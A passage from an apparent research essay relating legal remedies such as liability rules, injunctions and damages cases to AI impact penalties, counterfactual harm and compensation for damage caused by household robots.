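A liability rule is useful when bargaining would prevent a change that could benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land called Guidacres, divided among 1,000 owners who each value their parcel at $8,000. A nearby town has 100,000 citizens who would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everyone better off. But each owner may hold out for part of the $2 million surplus. If enough of them demand more than $10,000, the total price exceeds what the park is worth to the town, and nobody builds it. Officials could avoid this by valuing the land themselves and requiring the owners to sell at that price.

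Accidents pose a similar problem. A property rule would require every driver to find the people he might injure and buy the right to injure them. Drivers can't do this, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay damages afterwards.

A thief is different because he knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. Calabresi and Melamed use this to explain why the law doesn't simply charge thieves the value of what they stole, even when they are caught. If it did, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing. The law adds a penalty, which Calabresi and Melamed call an "undefinable kicker", to deter this.

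An agent that plans ahead often resembles the thief more than the driver. If the household robot predicts that taking the short path will break a vase, it may be able to ask the owner beforehand. By this reasoning it should ask, and paying $40 afterwards would not be enough. The fire with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is closer to a car accident, because the robot cannot predict whether a particular errand will start it.

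#### The difficulty of valuation

How well a liability rule works depends on how accurate the price is. Suppose Taney says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may be attached to the place. Officials usually can't tell, so they pay the market value and accept that some owners will get too little.

*Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (Kennedy and Fisher, 2006) traces the later debate over errors in court-set damages. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out that if courts set damages too low, people will override others' entitlements too often, and if courts set them too high, people will do so too rarely. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell replied that, for harms such as pollution, damages need to be right only on average. James Krier and Stewart Schwab doubted that courts could estimate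 even the average harm cheaply.

Damages set at the average loss can lead to an efficient decision without fully compensating everyone. Suppose a factory gains $750 from operating, and its smoke costs three neighbours $50, $100 and $450. If the court makes the factory pay each neighbour the average loss of $200, it pays $600 in total, which equals the total harm. The factory keeps operating, which is efficient because its gain exceeds the harm. But the third neighbour is still $250 worse off, so the outcome fails the compensability test, which requires that no individual be left worse off.

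Kaplow and Shavell themselves preferred property rules for physical possessions. If anyone could take a car by paying a court's valuation, the owner could take it back at the same price, and the two could keep taking it from each other indefinitely. An owner who valued the car above that price would have to pay off every potential taker or spend money on locks. Software agents would make this problem worse, because there could be thousands of potential takers, each able to act at almost no cost.

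#### Distribution and forbidden sales

The choice of rule also affects how wealth is distributed. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal, employs low-income workers and pollutes a wealthy neighbourhood. An injunction or a large award of damages might close the factory and put its workers out of work. If the homeowners had no remedy, the workers would keep their jobs but the smoke would continue. Calabresi and Melamed add another option, which lets the homeowners force the factory to use cleaner coal if they pay for the change. An Arizona court soon did something similar. According to Kennedy and Fisher, it ordered a cattle feedlot to stop being a nuisance to a new retirement community, and required the developer who had built homes nearby to pay the feedlot's reasonable moving or closing costs.

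Inalienability rules need a different justification, since they block sales that both parties want. One reason is harm to others, as when Taney sells his land to a polluter and his neighbours suffer. Another is that people sometimes want protection from their own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A government may also believe it knows better than the seller, or it may want to benefit a particular group. Calabresi and Melamed warn that officials can claim to be protecting the seller when their real aim is to benefit that group. They also mention the worry that pollution which is tolerable today might leave later generations with damage that they cannot reverse and that no payment between the present parties would address.

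### The irreparable injury rule

American and English courts traditionally preferred to award money. Under the irreparable injury rule, a court will not order a defendant to prevent a harm if awarding damages afterward would be adequate. A smashed $40 vase is a reparable injury in law, even though nobody can put the vase back together, because its owner can buy another. By contrast, most federal appeals courts presume irreparable injury in constitutional cases, as DiSarro (2013) notes, whether or not anything is physically damaged.

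The rule is partly an accident of history. England had separate courts of law, which mostly awarded money, and a court of equity, where the chancellor could order people to act. Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, explains that a single chancellor could avoid being overwhelmed by turning away plaintiffs whom the law courts could help. Most American judges can now grant both kinds of remedy, so the rule no longer serves that purpose.

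Laycock (1990), in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that the rule, which bars an injunction when damages are adequate, almost never affects the result. Judges recite it, but if they want to grant a permanent injunction they find that damages are inadequate. They can do this easily because courts generally consider damages adequate only if the plaintiff can use them to replace what was lost, which is possible for a ton of wheat but not for a family's letters. Courts therefore rarely hold a plaintiff to damages when the loss is hard to replace. Laycock found that their real reasons for refusing an injunction concern the defendant's interests or the workings of the legal system.

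Contracts for unique goods follow the same pattern. *When damages are not an adequate remedy*, a guide to English practice by the law firm Nabarro, says a court may order specific performance when the buyer can't find a substitute on the market. *Specific Performance*, a Canadian textbook chapter by Berryman, says courts are generally reluctant to order the delivery of goods but make an exception for those of "rare beauty and distinction". A buyer of ordinary wheat gets the difference in price and buys elsewhere. Courts have traditionally treated land like rare goods, on the theory that no two plots are the same, and have ordered sellers to transfer it even when a similar house was for sale next door.

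The compensability test would give a different answer in many of these cases. A collector might accept $20,000 in place of a painting, which would make the loss compensable in the economist's sense. A court could still order the seller to deliver the painting, because $20,000 would not buy another one and the court cannot reliably find out whether the collector's figure is $20,000 or $60,000. Courts treat money as adequate roughly when the plaintiff can use it to buy a replacement, while the test requires only that the plaintiff be equally well off with the money.

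#### The Supreme Court brings the rule back

Laycock's view became the usual one among scholars of remedies, but the US Supreme Court took the opposite view. Bray describes eleven cases, decided from 1999 onwards, in which the Court insisted on the old distinction between legal and equitable remedies. The best known is *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). MercExchange held a patent on an electronic market and had tried to license it to eBay, but the two companies could not agree on terms. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent. The trial court refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially itself. An appeals court reversed, applying its general rule that infringement leads to an injunction except in unusual cases.

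The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches as too categorical. It held that a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction has to show four things:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- remedies such as damages are inadequate to compensate for it;
- an injunction is warranted in view of the hardships to both sides;
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, in separate concurrences that other justices joined, disagreed about how often money would be enough. Roberts noted that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since at least the early 19th century. This did not surprise him, because a right to exclude others is hard to protect if infringers can use the invention against the owner's wishes and pay later. Kennedy was concerned about firms that buy patents mainly to collect licence fees. Such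 a firm may use a patent on one small component to threaten to shut down an entire product. He wrote that damages may well be enough in that case, since the firm wants the injunction as a bargaining tool. The Guidacres landowners who hold out for a share of the surplus pose the same problem.

According to Bray, scholars of remedies had never heard of this "traditional" four-part test, although each part had a long history. The test soon spread beyond patents. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar exercises, the Court required plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction, which is issued before the final ruling, to show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Court applied the *eBay* test to an environmental statute. By April 2015, federal courts had cited *eBay* in 1,747 opinions and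 state courts in only 14.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Laycock counted case outcomes and found that the rule no longer determined them, while Bray describes what plaintiffs must now prove in federal court. A judge who wants to grant an injunction may still be able to describe almost any loss as irreparable. But a plaintiff like MercExchange, whose business is selling permission to use its patents, now has a harder case. Because such an owner would have sold permission anyway, money seems to be enough, even though the owner never got to set the price.

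### A dock and a cement plant

Two older cases show courts accepting payment for different reasons. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1910), a steamship had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm came up. No tug would come out for it, so the crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. Wind and waves threw the hull against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

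The court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly, since the ship might have been lost if it had left. But the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock, so the shipowner had to pay for the damage. The dock owner couldn't have lawfully cut the ship loose. In a similar case two years earlier, *Ploof v. Putnam*, the Vermont Supreme Court had held that a dock owner could be liable when his employee cast off a family's boat in a storm.

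In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects the dock in good weather and a liability rule protects it in a storm. The rule changes because there was no time to negotiate in the storm, and a dock owner who could refuse might have demanded nearly the whole value of the ship. The loss was also easy to price, because a carpenter could repair the dock. An agent could reasonably follow the same rule in an emergency and break a window to let people out of a burning house, with the agent's owner paying for the glass.

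In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany asked for an injunction because the plant covered them in dust and shook their houses. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial court put the neighbours' total permanent loss at $185,000. Although there was no emergency, New York's highest court ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages, a single sum for all past and future harm. Kennedy and Fisher treat the result as a classic liability rule, since the company could buy the right to pollute at a price the neighbours had not agreed to.

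The court had considered giving the company a limited time to find a cleaner method. It decided against this because better ways to reduce dust depended on research across the whole industry, which the company did not control. One judge dissented because he thought the decision licensed a continuing wrong. He added that once the company had paid, it would have no further incentive to reduce the dust.

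*Boomer* fits poorly with the idea that land is irreplaceable. The neighbours' homes were as unique as any other land, and nobody showed that the neighbours would willingly have sold the right to cover their homes in dust for $185,000. The court accepted money because closing the plant would have cost so much. Laycock (2012), in *The Neglected Defense of Undue Hardship*, argues that this was not new, because New York courts, like others, had long recognised undue hardship as a defence against injunctions. Under the two main conditions Bray describes, the injunction must burden the defendant much more than it benefits the plaintiff, and the defendant must have acted in good faith. A court may therefore award damages and let a wall stand if someone built it slightly over the boundary by mistake, but it may order the wall removed, even at great expense, if the builder knew where the boundary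 was.

The compensability test includes neither condition. Its formula contains the victims' losses and a budget, but not the cost of avoiding the harm or what the agent knew. If the Albany neighbours would have accepted $185,000, a cement plant with a budget of $200,000 would pass the test without installing a $10 filter that could have stopped the dust, whereas a court would have ordered the plant to install it.

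Some scholars think courts already rely too much on such balancing. Brooks (2023) argues that judges who choose a preliminary remedy by weighing fairness, the public interest and irreparable harm can end up replacing the substantive law. Similarly, an agent that weighs the pros and cons every time may follow its owner's rule, such as "stay out of the neighbour's garden", only when there is little to gain by breaking it.

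### Prohibitions, prices and the "bad man"

Lemley and Casey connect these remedies to how programmers write instructions. They start with two views of what a law is for. On the normative view, a red light forbids drivers to cross, and the fine exists because the police can't physically stop everyone. On the economic view, a red light only signals that crossing carries a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of an accident, and drivers may decide whether it is worth it.

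The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described the second attitude in 1897. He wrote that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences that knowing the law lets him predict. Most people aren't like this. Lemley and Casey cite an Ohio case in which the court thought it absurd to suppose that someone would have driven differently before a fatal crash if the available damages had been different. But a robot has no conscience to influence its choices unless someone programs a substitute.

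A programmer has two basic ways to tell a robot not to cross on red. One is an IF, THEN statement: if the light is red, then do not enter the intersection. Lemley and Casey compare this to an injunction. The other is to give crossing on red a negative weight in the robot's calculations, which they compare to a liability rule. An infinite weight has the same effect as a prohibition, but a finite weight is a "price," so the robot will cross whenever the benefit of crossing exceeds it.

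They expect robots to treat most legal rules as weights, because absolute prohibitions work badly. "Don't run a red light" really means something like "don't run a red light unless you have a good reason and it seems safe". A good reason might be that a truck is about to hit the car from behind. The programmer of an IF, THEN rule would have to list every such exception in advance. This difficulty led designers to look for general measures of impact.

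A flat rule such as "never enter the garden" is stricter than an injunction, which a plaintiff can usually sell. If the neighbours had obtained a lasting injunction against the cement plant, each could have agreed not to enforce it in return for payment. The flat rule doesn't allow the neighbour to consent, so it works more like an inalienability rule. To reproduce a property rule, the programmer would have to write "never enter the garden unless the neighbour has agreed". The robot would then need to work out who the neighbour is, ask, and recognise a genuine answer.

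### A finite penalty weight is a price

Impact penalties are weights of exactly this kind. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, *U* = *u* − μ*R*, suppose an action raises the task score by Δ*u* and the measured impact by Δ*R*. The agent prefers taking the action to leaving it out whenever

$$\Delta u > \mu\,\Delta R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{\Delta u}{\Delta R} > \mu .$$

So μ is the number of task points the agent has to gain for each unit of impact it causes. If the agent's owner values a task point at *v* dollars, μ sets a price of μ*v* dollars per unit of impact. The weights β in relative reachability and λ in attainable utility preservation set prices in the same way, although the latter's unit of impact is a change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. A designer who adopts an impact penalty to avoid pricing harm therefore still prices it, usually without working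 out the dollar figure.

An impact penalty can be far from what any owner would charge for the damage. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for a delivery worth $5, so each point is worth 10 cents. It works in a room with a hundred $40 vases, and its designer uses undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline and a weight of 10. Breaking the first vase counts as half a unit of impact, so the robot loses 5 points, worth 50 cents. To charge the full $40, the designer would have to raise the weight to 800.

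At that weight, breaking the first vase loses the robot 400 points and a whole delivery earns only 50, so it will never break one. A finite penalty can therefore work as a prohibition if it exceeds everything the agent could gain. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the task score to have a maximum, and why an AUP agent in the gridworlds stopped finishing its task once λ passed 1. But if the robot switches to deliveries worth 1,000 points each and breaking a vase is the only way to finish in time, it will break the vase despite the 400-point penalty. Laycock makes a related point about *Boomer*. Later proceedings in that case showed that even awards above compensation, including punitive damages, can function as liability rules, because a defendant who stands to gain enough will still pay them.

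The penalty per vase also falls as the robot breaks more of them. If it knocks over a shelf holding all hundred vases, relative reachability counts slightly less than one unit of impact, because one unit is the maximum. Even at a weight of 800, the penalty is about 800 points, or $80, for vases that cost $4,000. A court that awarded damages this way would do little to deter people from causing greater damage.

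The designer subtracts points from the robot's reward, but the owner of the vases receives nothing. An impact penalty is therefore more like a fine or a tax on harm than like damages. It may discourage the robot, but if the robot breaks a vase anyway, the owner remains worse off unless somebody arranges compensation separately.

Changing the weight changes the size of the penalty but none of this. The 2026 calibration method, for example, lets the penalty change with experience. Nayebi's version of AUP is an exception because no amount of task reward can outweigh an avoidable impact, but this rules out the trade-offs that make a finite weight useful.

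The baseline determines how often the agent incurs a penalty for a lasting effect. With the inaction baseline, it incurs one at every later step, much as a factory might face a new lawsuit for each year of dust. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it incurs the penalty once, just as the cement company paid once. The dissenting judge in *Boomer* expected the company to lose interest in reducing its dust after paying. Similarly, the agent that opened the front door has no reason to go back and close it.

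## Where do the money test and impact measures disagree?

Someone who breaks a neighbour's vase and buys an identical one has usually put things right. The compensability test gives the same result because the neighbour is no worse off. Relative reachability, however, can give a higher penalty after the purchase than before it. A four-state model shows how this happens.

### A vase, some letters and a purse

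Suppose a household robot carries its owner's purse and might damage an object that belongs to a neighbour. Each state records whether the object is intact and whether the purse is full. The robot can destroy the object and spend the money, but it cannot earn more. A full purse holds exactly enough for one payment. In one version the object is a vase that costs $40 to replace, and in the other it is a bundle of family letters, for which the neighbour would accept $500.

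At the start, the object is intact, the purse is full, and the robot can reach all four states. With no discount for how long each change takes (γ = 1), relative reachability is the share of these states that the robot can no longer reach.

After breaking the vase, the robot can leave things as they are, waste the money, or buy a new vase. It can no longer have both a whole vase and a full purse, so it has lost one of four states and the score is 0.25. If it then buys the new vase, it also loses the state with a broken vase and a full purse, and the score rises to 0.5.

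No shop sells the letters, so once the robot has burned them, it cannot reach either of the states in which they exist, and the score is 0.5. Paying the neighbour $500 also empties the purse. The robot can then reach only its current state, and the score rises to 0.75.

| What the robot has done | Score with the purse in the state | Score with the purse left out | Neighbour's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
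| Broken the vase | 0.25 | 0 | $40 |
| Broken the vase and bought a new one | 0.5 | 0 | $0 |
| Burned the letters | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500 |
| Burned the letters and paid $500 | 0.75 | 0.5 | $0 |

Paying raises the measured impact in both stories, and a vase that the robot has replaced scores the same as letters that nobody has paid for. The totals don't change with the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalises breaking the vase and buying a new one separately, at 0.25 each. At a weight of 800, the robot would lose 200 points for each. Unless its task reward covers repairs, it does better to keep the money and not replace the neighbour's vase.

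A designer could leave the purse out of the state, so that only "intact" and "broken" remain. Breaking the vase then scores 0, because the robot can always buy another. Burning the letters scores 0.5, and payment doesn't change that. These scores look more sensible, but the vase scores 0 whether or not the robot actually replaces it. A robot that breaks the vase and walks away gets the same score as one that buys a replacement, so Sen's objection to the Kaldor-Hicks criterion also applies here. Discounting helps a little. If a replacement takes ten steps and γ = 0.99, the broken vase scores about 0.05 until the new one arrives.

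Recording the neighbour's purse as well would not fix the problem in the letters example. The $500 would move from one purse to the other, the robot could not move it back, and the score would still rise to 0.75.

### Earning and paying under AUP

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the same four scores if the designer supplies one auxiliary goal for each state and leaves out the scaling. AUP also counts gains, which makes no difference while the robot can only lose options but does matter once it can earn money.

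Suppose a robot controls $100 and has a single auxiliary goal, worth one point for every dollar it could spend. It earns another $100, then pays $100 to the neighbour whose letters it burned. The score it could attain goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100. With the inaction baseline, the comparison is always with the original 100:

$$|200-100| = 100 \ \text{ after earning}, \qquad |100-100| = 0 \ \text{ after paying}.$$

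With the stepwise inaction baseline, it is with the score just before each step:

$$|200-100| = 100 \ \text{ for earning}, \qquad |100-200| = 100 \ \text{ for paying}.$$

The two changes cancel under the inaction baseline, while the stepwise baseline penalises both. (Dividing by AUP's scale turns the two stepwise penalties into 1 and 0.5.) Neither result depends on the neighbour receiving the money. If the robot shredded the $100 instead, the changes would still cancel under the inaction baseline, and the stepwise penalties would be the same. The cancellation is therefore ordinary offsetting, and it looks like compensation only because the money went to the neighbour.

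### Compensable harms and reversible ones

Call a harm reversible if the agent could restore the earlier state, and compensable if it passes the compensability test. With a budget of $100, all four combinations are possible:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Compensable** | The robot leaves a crate across a neighbour's drive for an hour, and the neighbour takes a $20 taxi. | It fells a timber tree that the neighbour was about to sell for $80. |
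| **Not compensable** | It locks the neighbour in a cellar overnight. No payment would have persuaded the neighbour to agree. | It burns letters that the family would not have given up for any sum. |

The money test and an undiscounted reachability measure roughly agree about the crate and the letters. They disagree about the tree, because the neighbour wanted to sell it anyway but the robot cannot put it back. They also disagree about the cellar. The robot can unlock the door at any time, so it loses no reachable states and the reachability measure gives it no penalty, even if a person is locked inside all night.

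Changing the penalty's weight cannot resolve these disagreements. Raising it increases the penalty for felling the tree but leaves the penalty for the cellar at zero, and lowering it makes the robot more likely to burn the letters.

A harm's place in the table can also change while the physical damage stays the same. The letters become compensable if the family would accept $90 for them. Whether a broken vase is reversible depends on whether the robot has money and a shop nearby.

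### Temporary losses and harmless changes

The cellar is an extreme case of a common problem. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for its entire shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while everyone else has to wait. The agent could return the tool at any time, so undiscounted reachability does not penalize it. Discounting would add a penalty, but its size would depend on how many steps the agent needs to walk back to the shed, not on how badly someone else needed the tool. The money test would measure what the people waiting had lost.

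The opposite error is to penalise a change that people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a small simulated world with a toy train that stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The robot can fetch a battery, but nothing replaces the batteries it uses. The train's owner wants it to keep running and would ask for no payment for a used battery. But using a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability penalises it. When the task reward included keeping the train running, the robot with this penalty did so only if the penalty weight was small. When the reward was only for reaching a door, the robot let the train stop.

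Shah and colleagues' method infers what people want from the state they left things in. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that using batteries was acceptable, and it passed both versions. It failed in another room, where it broke a vase that stood far from any path the human would have taken. Because the human would not have gone near the vase anyway, finding it intact gave the robot no evidence that anyone cared about it. Relative reachability avoided the vase. A compensability test has a similar weakness to Shah and colleagues' method, because it depends on knowing what the vase is worth to someone. An impact measure can protect things that nobody has told the agent about.

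Better prediction can lead an impact measure to penalize more harmless changes. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, an agent may change the weather just by moving around. An agent with a powerful physics engine could foresee such effects, and a penalty on all of them would discourage it from moving at all. Lowering the penalty's weight lets the agent move but also weakens the penalty for causing a hurricane. The money test separates these cases because people would need far more compensation for a hurricane than for a slightly different breeze.

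### The agent's options and the victim's loss

These disagreements all arise because relative reachability and AUP track what the agent can still do, while compensation depends on how the victim fares. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the same criticism in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, writing that both measures quantify what an agent forecloses "from the agent's perspective".

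Turner and colleagues wanted to keep the agent correctable, and the agent's own abilities are the right thing to measure for that purpose. Those abilities also work as a stand-in for people's abilities when both depend on the same things. A robot that wrecks the only lift in a building loses access to the upper floors along with everyone else. But a robot that can climb stairs loses almost nothing by removing a wheelchair ramp, even though a neighbour may then be unable to leave the house.

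Impact measures based on the agent's own options are worst at assessing compensation, because compensation moves resources from the agent's side to the victim's. They include the money paid but not the victim's gain from receiving it.

Heitzig and Potham measure human options instead. For each goal *g* that a person might have, let *C<sub>g</sub>* be the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

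$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where ζ is a number above 1 (they favour 2) that gives extra credit for reliable options. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose the loss of the letters rules out two of the four. The neighbour is down to 1 bit. If $500 opens up two other goals, the neighbour is back at 2 bits, so payment now lowers the measured harm. But the formula counts every goal equally. It would treat the neighbour as fully restored even if the two new goals were restaurant meals and the two lost ones were reading a dead parent's letters and passing them on to a child.

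Heitzig and Potham are much stricter about trade-offs between people. Their total gives so much weight to those with the least power that, at one setting (ξ = 3), no gain to seven people who start with 1 bit of power each can make up for taking an eighth person's last bit. They derive the measure from axioms and work through toy cases, but report no experiments.

### Counterfactual harm

A more direct approach is to compare how a person fares with how the same person would have fared otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the expected harm of an action *a* as

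$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_a)\big].$$

*U<sub>a</sub>* is the person's well-being after the action, and *U*<sub>default</sub> is what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. If well-being is measured in dollars, the harm is in effect the expected payment in the compensability test. Breaking the vase does $40 of harm, while breaking and replacing it does none.

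Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both save 80% of patients, so an agent that considers only survival cannot choose between them. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act over many steps, where an action that is better on average can still leave many individuals worse off.

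Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm *h*, multiplied by a weight λ, from the person's utility, so an agent with a positive λ will cause harm only if the benefit is greater than the harm. They tried this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. Choosing a dose somewhat below the one with the largest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

Penalising harm also differs from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice has an investment with an uncertain return, and her AI assistant finds a trade that adds $10 for certain. A harm-averse assistant may make the trade and never reduces her expected return. An assistant that penalises variance heavily enough shrinks or cancels the investment, because its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. Like harm penalties, impact measures with an inaction baseline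 make this distinction, but they apply it to changes in the world rather than losses to Alice.

A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes, and Richens and colleagues need a causal model to infer the other. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, stress that even a randomised trial only sets limits on the share of patients harmed. They also give a tuberculosis example in which pairwise comparisons form a cycle. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment.

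The circle arises because the comparison counts how many patients do worse but ignores how much worse they do. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of each loss, as the compensability test does. In Sawant and Stensrud's example, scoring the six possible outcomes from 1 to 6 gives all three options the same average, 3.5. Both the formula and the compensability test still depend on an unobserved outcome, because someone has to estimate how the neighbour would have been without the robot.

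### What counts as a loss, and to whom

Richens and colleagues' definition depends on choosing a default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead. They also require the action to be a cause of the outcome, a condition that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes as the mark of "causal" accounts of harm, as opposed to counterfactual ones. If an action caused outcome *o* and an alternative would have led to *o′*, the harm is

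$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

where *u* is the person's utility and *d* the default. Beckers and colleagues take the largest value over the available alternatives.

"Compensable Harm and Low Impact in the Design of AI Agents" gives the example of a $100 restaurant bill with a customary tip of $20. If Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because she had no better option. If she leaves only $1 of the $5, the harm is $4. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the harm is zero, even though the waiter would have preferred $30.

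The default serves some of the same purpose as entitlements in law. If the default for a hospital is what it would earn from patients who are actually ill, a cancer cure does it no harm. But someone has to choose the default, and the choice can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, and surgery restores full health, worth 1, but carries some risk of death, worth 0. If that risk is 10% and the default is 1, medication does 0.5 of harm and surgery does 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the default is 0.5, medication is less harmful, because it does no harm and surgery does 0.05.

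Beckers and colleagues also disagree with Richens and colleagues about the two treatments. They compare each treatment with the alternatives the doctor passed over and with no treatment, and conclude that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. A patient who dies after receiving the less effective drug may have a complaint even though the drug did nothing.

Adding up harm across people also hides how the harm is distributed, and the compensability test has the same problem because it adds up payments. Two policies might each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000, but people would object far more to one whose 1,000 victims all belonged to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty for policies under which a listed group suffers much more than the average. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* instead judges an action by its effect on the person it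 treats worst. In its simulated world, where people ask an agent for water, an action scores 1 if it harms nobody, 0.2 if it leads to a missed request and 0 if it poisons someone, regardless of any benefit to others. The agent may not choose an action that scores below 0.5 if a better one is available. The scores include later effects, so an agent that puts off a request until it is too late to help safely already scores 0.2.

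### Rewarding an agent for other people's welfare

Alamdari and colleagues include other people's welfare in the agent's reward. When the agent finishes, it receives its own reward plus a share of how well others can expect to do from then on. "Caring coefficients" set how much each party counts.

One of their examples resembles the errand through the neighbour's garden. Three agents want to reach an exit and lose one point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. If the learning agent's coefficient for the owner is 0, it walks through. If the coefficient is 1, it goes around. If it is 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. The fence protects the owner's garden but makes the third agent worse off, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the coefficients.

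In a second experiment, two agents needed the same key to finish a task. A selfish agent left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the other's by 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 on the other agent's score was enough to make the first agent return it. Relative reachability has no term for those 90 points.

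Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that penalises harm without rewarding help. It replaces the others' expected welfare with

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big),$$

where each *V* is a possible account of how well others will do, *P*(*V*) is its probability, *s*₀ is the starting state and *s′* the final one. Improvements beyond the starting level add nothing. Suppose *V* describes only the neighbour. Burning the letters lowers *V*, and paying $500 brings it back to its starting level, so the agent that pays loses nothing. Alamdari and colleagues concede that an agent might cause damage and then do "just enough good to counterbalance" it. If the damage and the good go to the same person, this is compensation. But *V* may also describe a whole group, and then a favour to one member can hide a loss to another. The compensability test rules this out by calculating each person's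 payment separately.

The approach needs a realistic set of value functions, but Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain one. Different people's scores may also be on very different scales. Measuring losses in money would avoid this problem.

The choice of baseline also matters here. If a designer penalises only losses to people and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot loses points for burning the letters and gets none back for paying the neighbour, so it again has no reason to pay. With the inaction baseline it does have a reason, because the penalty continues until the neighbour is as well off as if the robot had done nothing. This second design also avoids the problem with the vase on the conveyor belt, because the rescue leaves the vase's owner better off and the robot gains nothing by letting the vase break.

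*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a later paper by the same group, describes a robot that cooks in a shared student kitchen and should not finish the milk if others might need some. One version of the robot's reward depends on how well off the other students will be, and another on which tasks they will still be able to start. If the robot uses the last of the milk and leaves $5 on the counter, a student who doesn't mind waiting may be fully compensated under the welfare version. Under the task version, the robot still loses reward if the shops are shut, because nobody can make porridge.

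## Can money replace options that have been lost?

A student who goes without porridge for one night loses very little. Losing a one-of-a-kind object can be serious, though, if nobody yet knew what they would want it for. A payment based on what the object seems to be worth today doesn't cover the lost chance to decide how to use it later, when people know more.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a family owns an old silver clock. They could melt it down for $90, this year or next. Next year a specialist will establish whether the clock is rare. There is an even chance that it will prove to be worth $160 to them as a clock, and an even chance that it will be worth nothing apart from its silver. The family can choose between three plans:

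| Plan | If the clock is rare | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melt it now | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Keep it for good | $160 | $0 | $80 |
| Wait for the specialist, then decide | $160 | $90 | $125 |

Waiting is best because the family can then keep the clock if it is rare and melt it if it is ordinary. If a robot destroys the clock, silver included, and an appraiser awards the family $80, its expected worth as a clock, they are $45 short of what they had. An appraiser who also considered the silver would award $90, the most they could expect if they had to decide today. They would still be short by $35, which is the value of waiting for the information.

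The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits this idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to Claude Henry, who wrote about irreplaceable assets in the same year. The chapter's example is a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops will bring, but not what genetic information the forest may contain. Only preserving the forest now leaves both choices open later. A government that compares only the average values of forest and farmland will therefore approve clearing too easily.

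If *D* is the gain from destroying the object and *V* its uncertain worth, the value of waiting is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, D)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[V],\, D) = 125 - 90 = 35.$$

Economists call this quasi-option value because "option value" already meant a quantity that depends on people's dislike of risk. The $35 does not depend on dislike of risk, so it exists even for a family that cares only about average outcomes.

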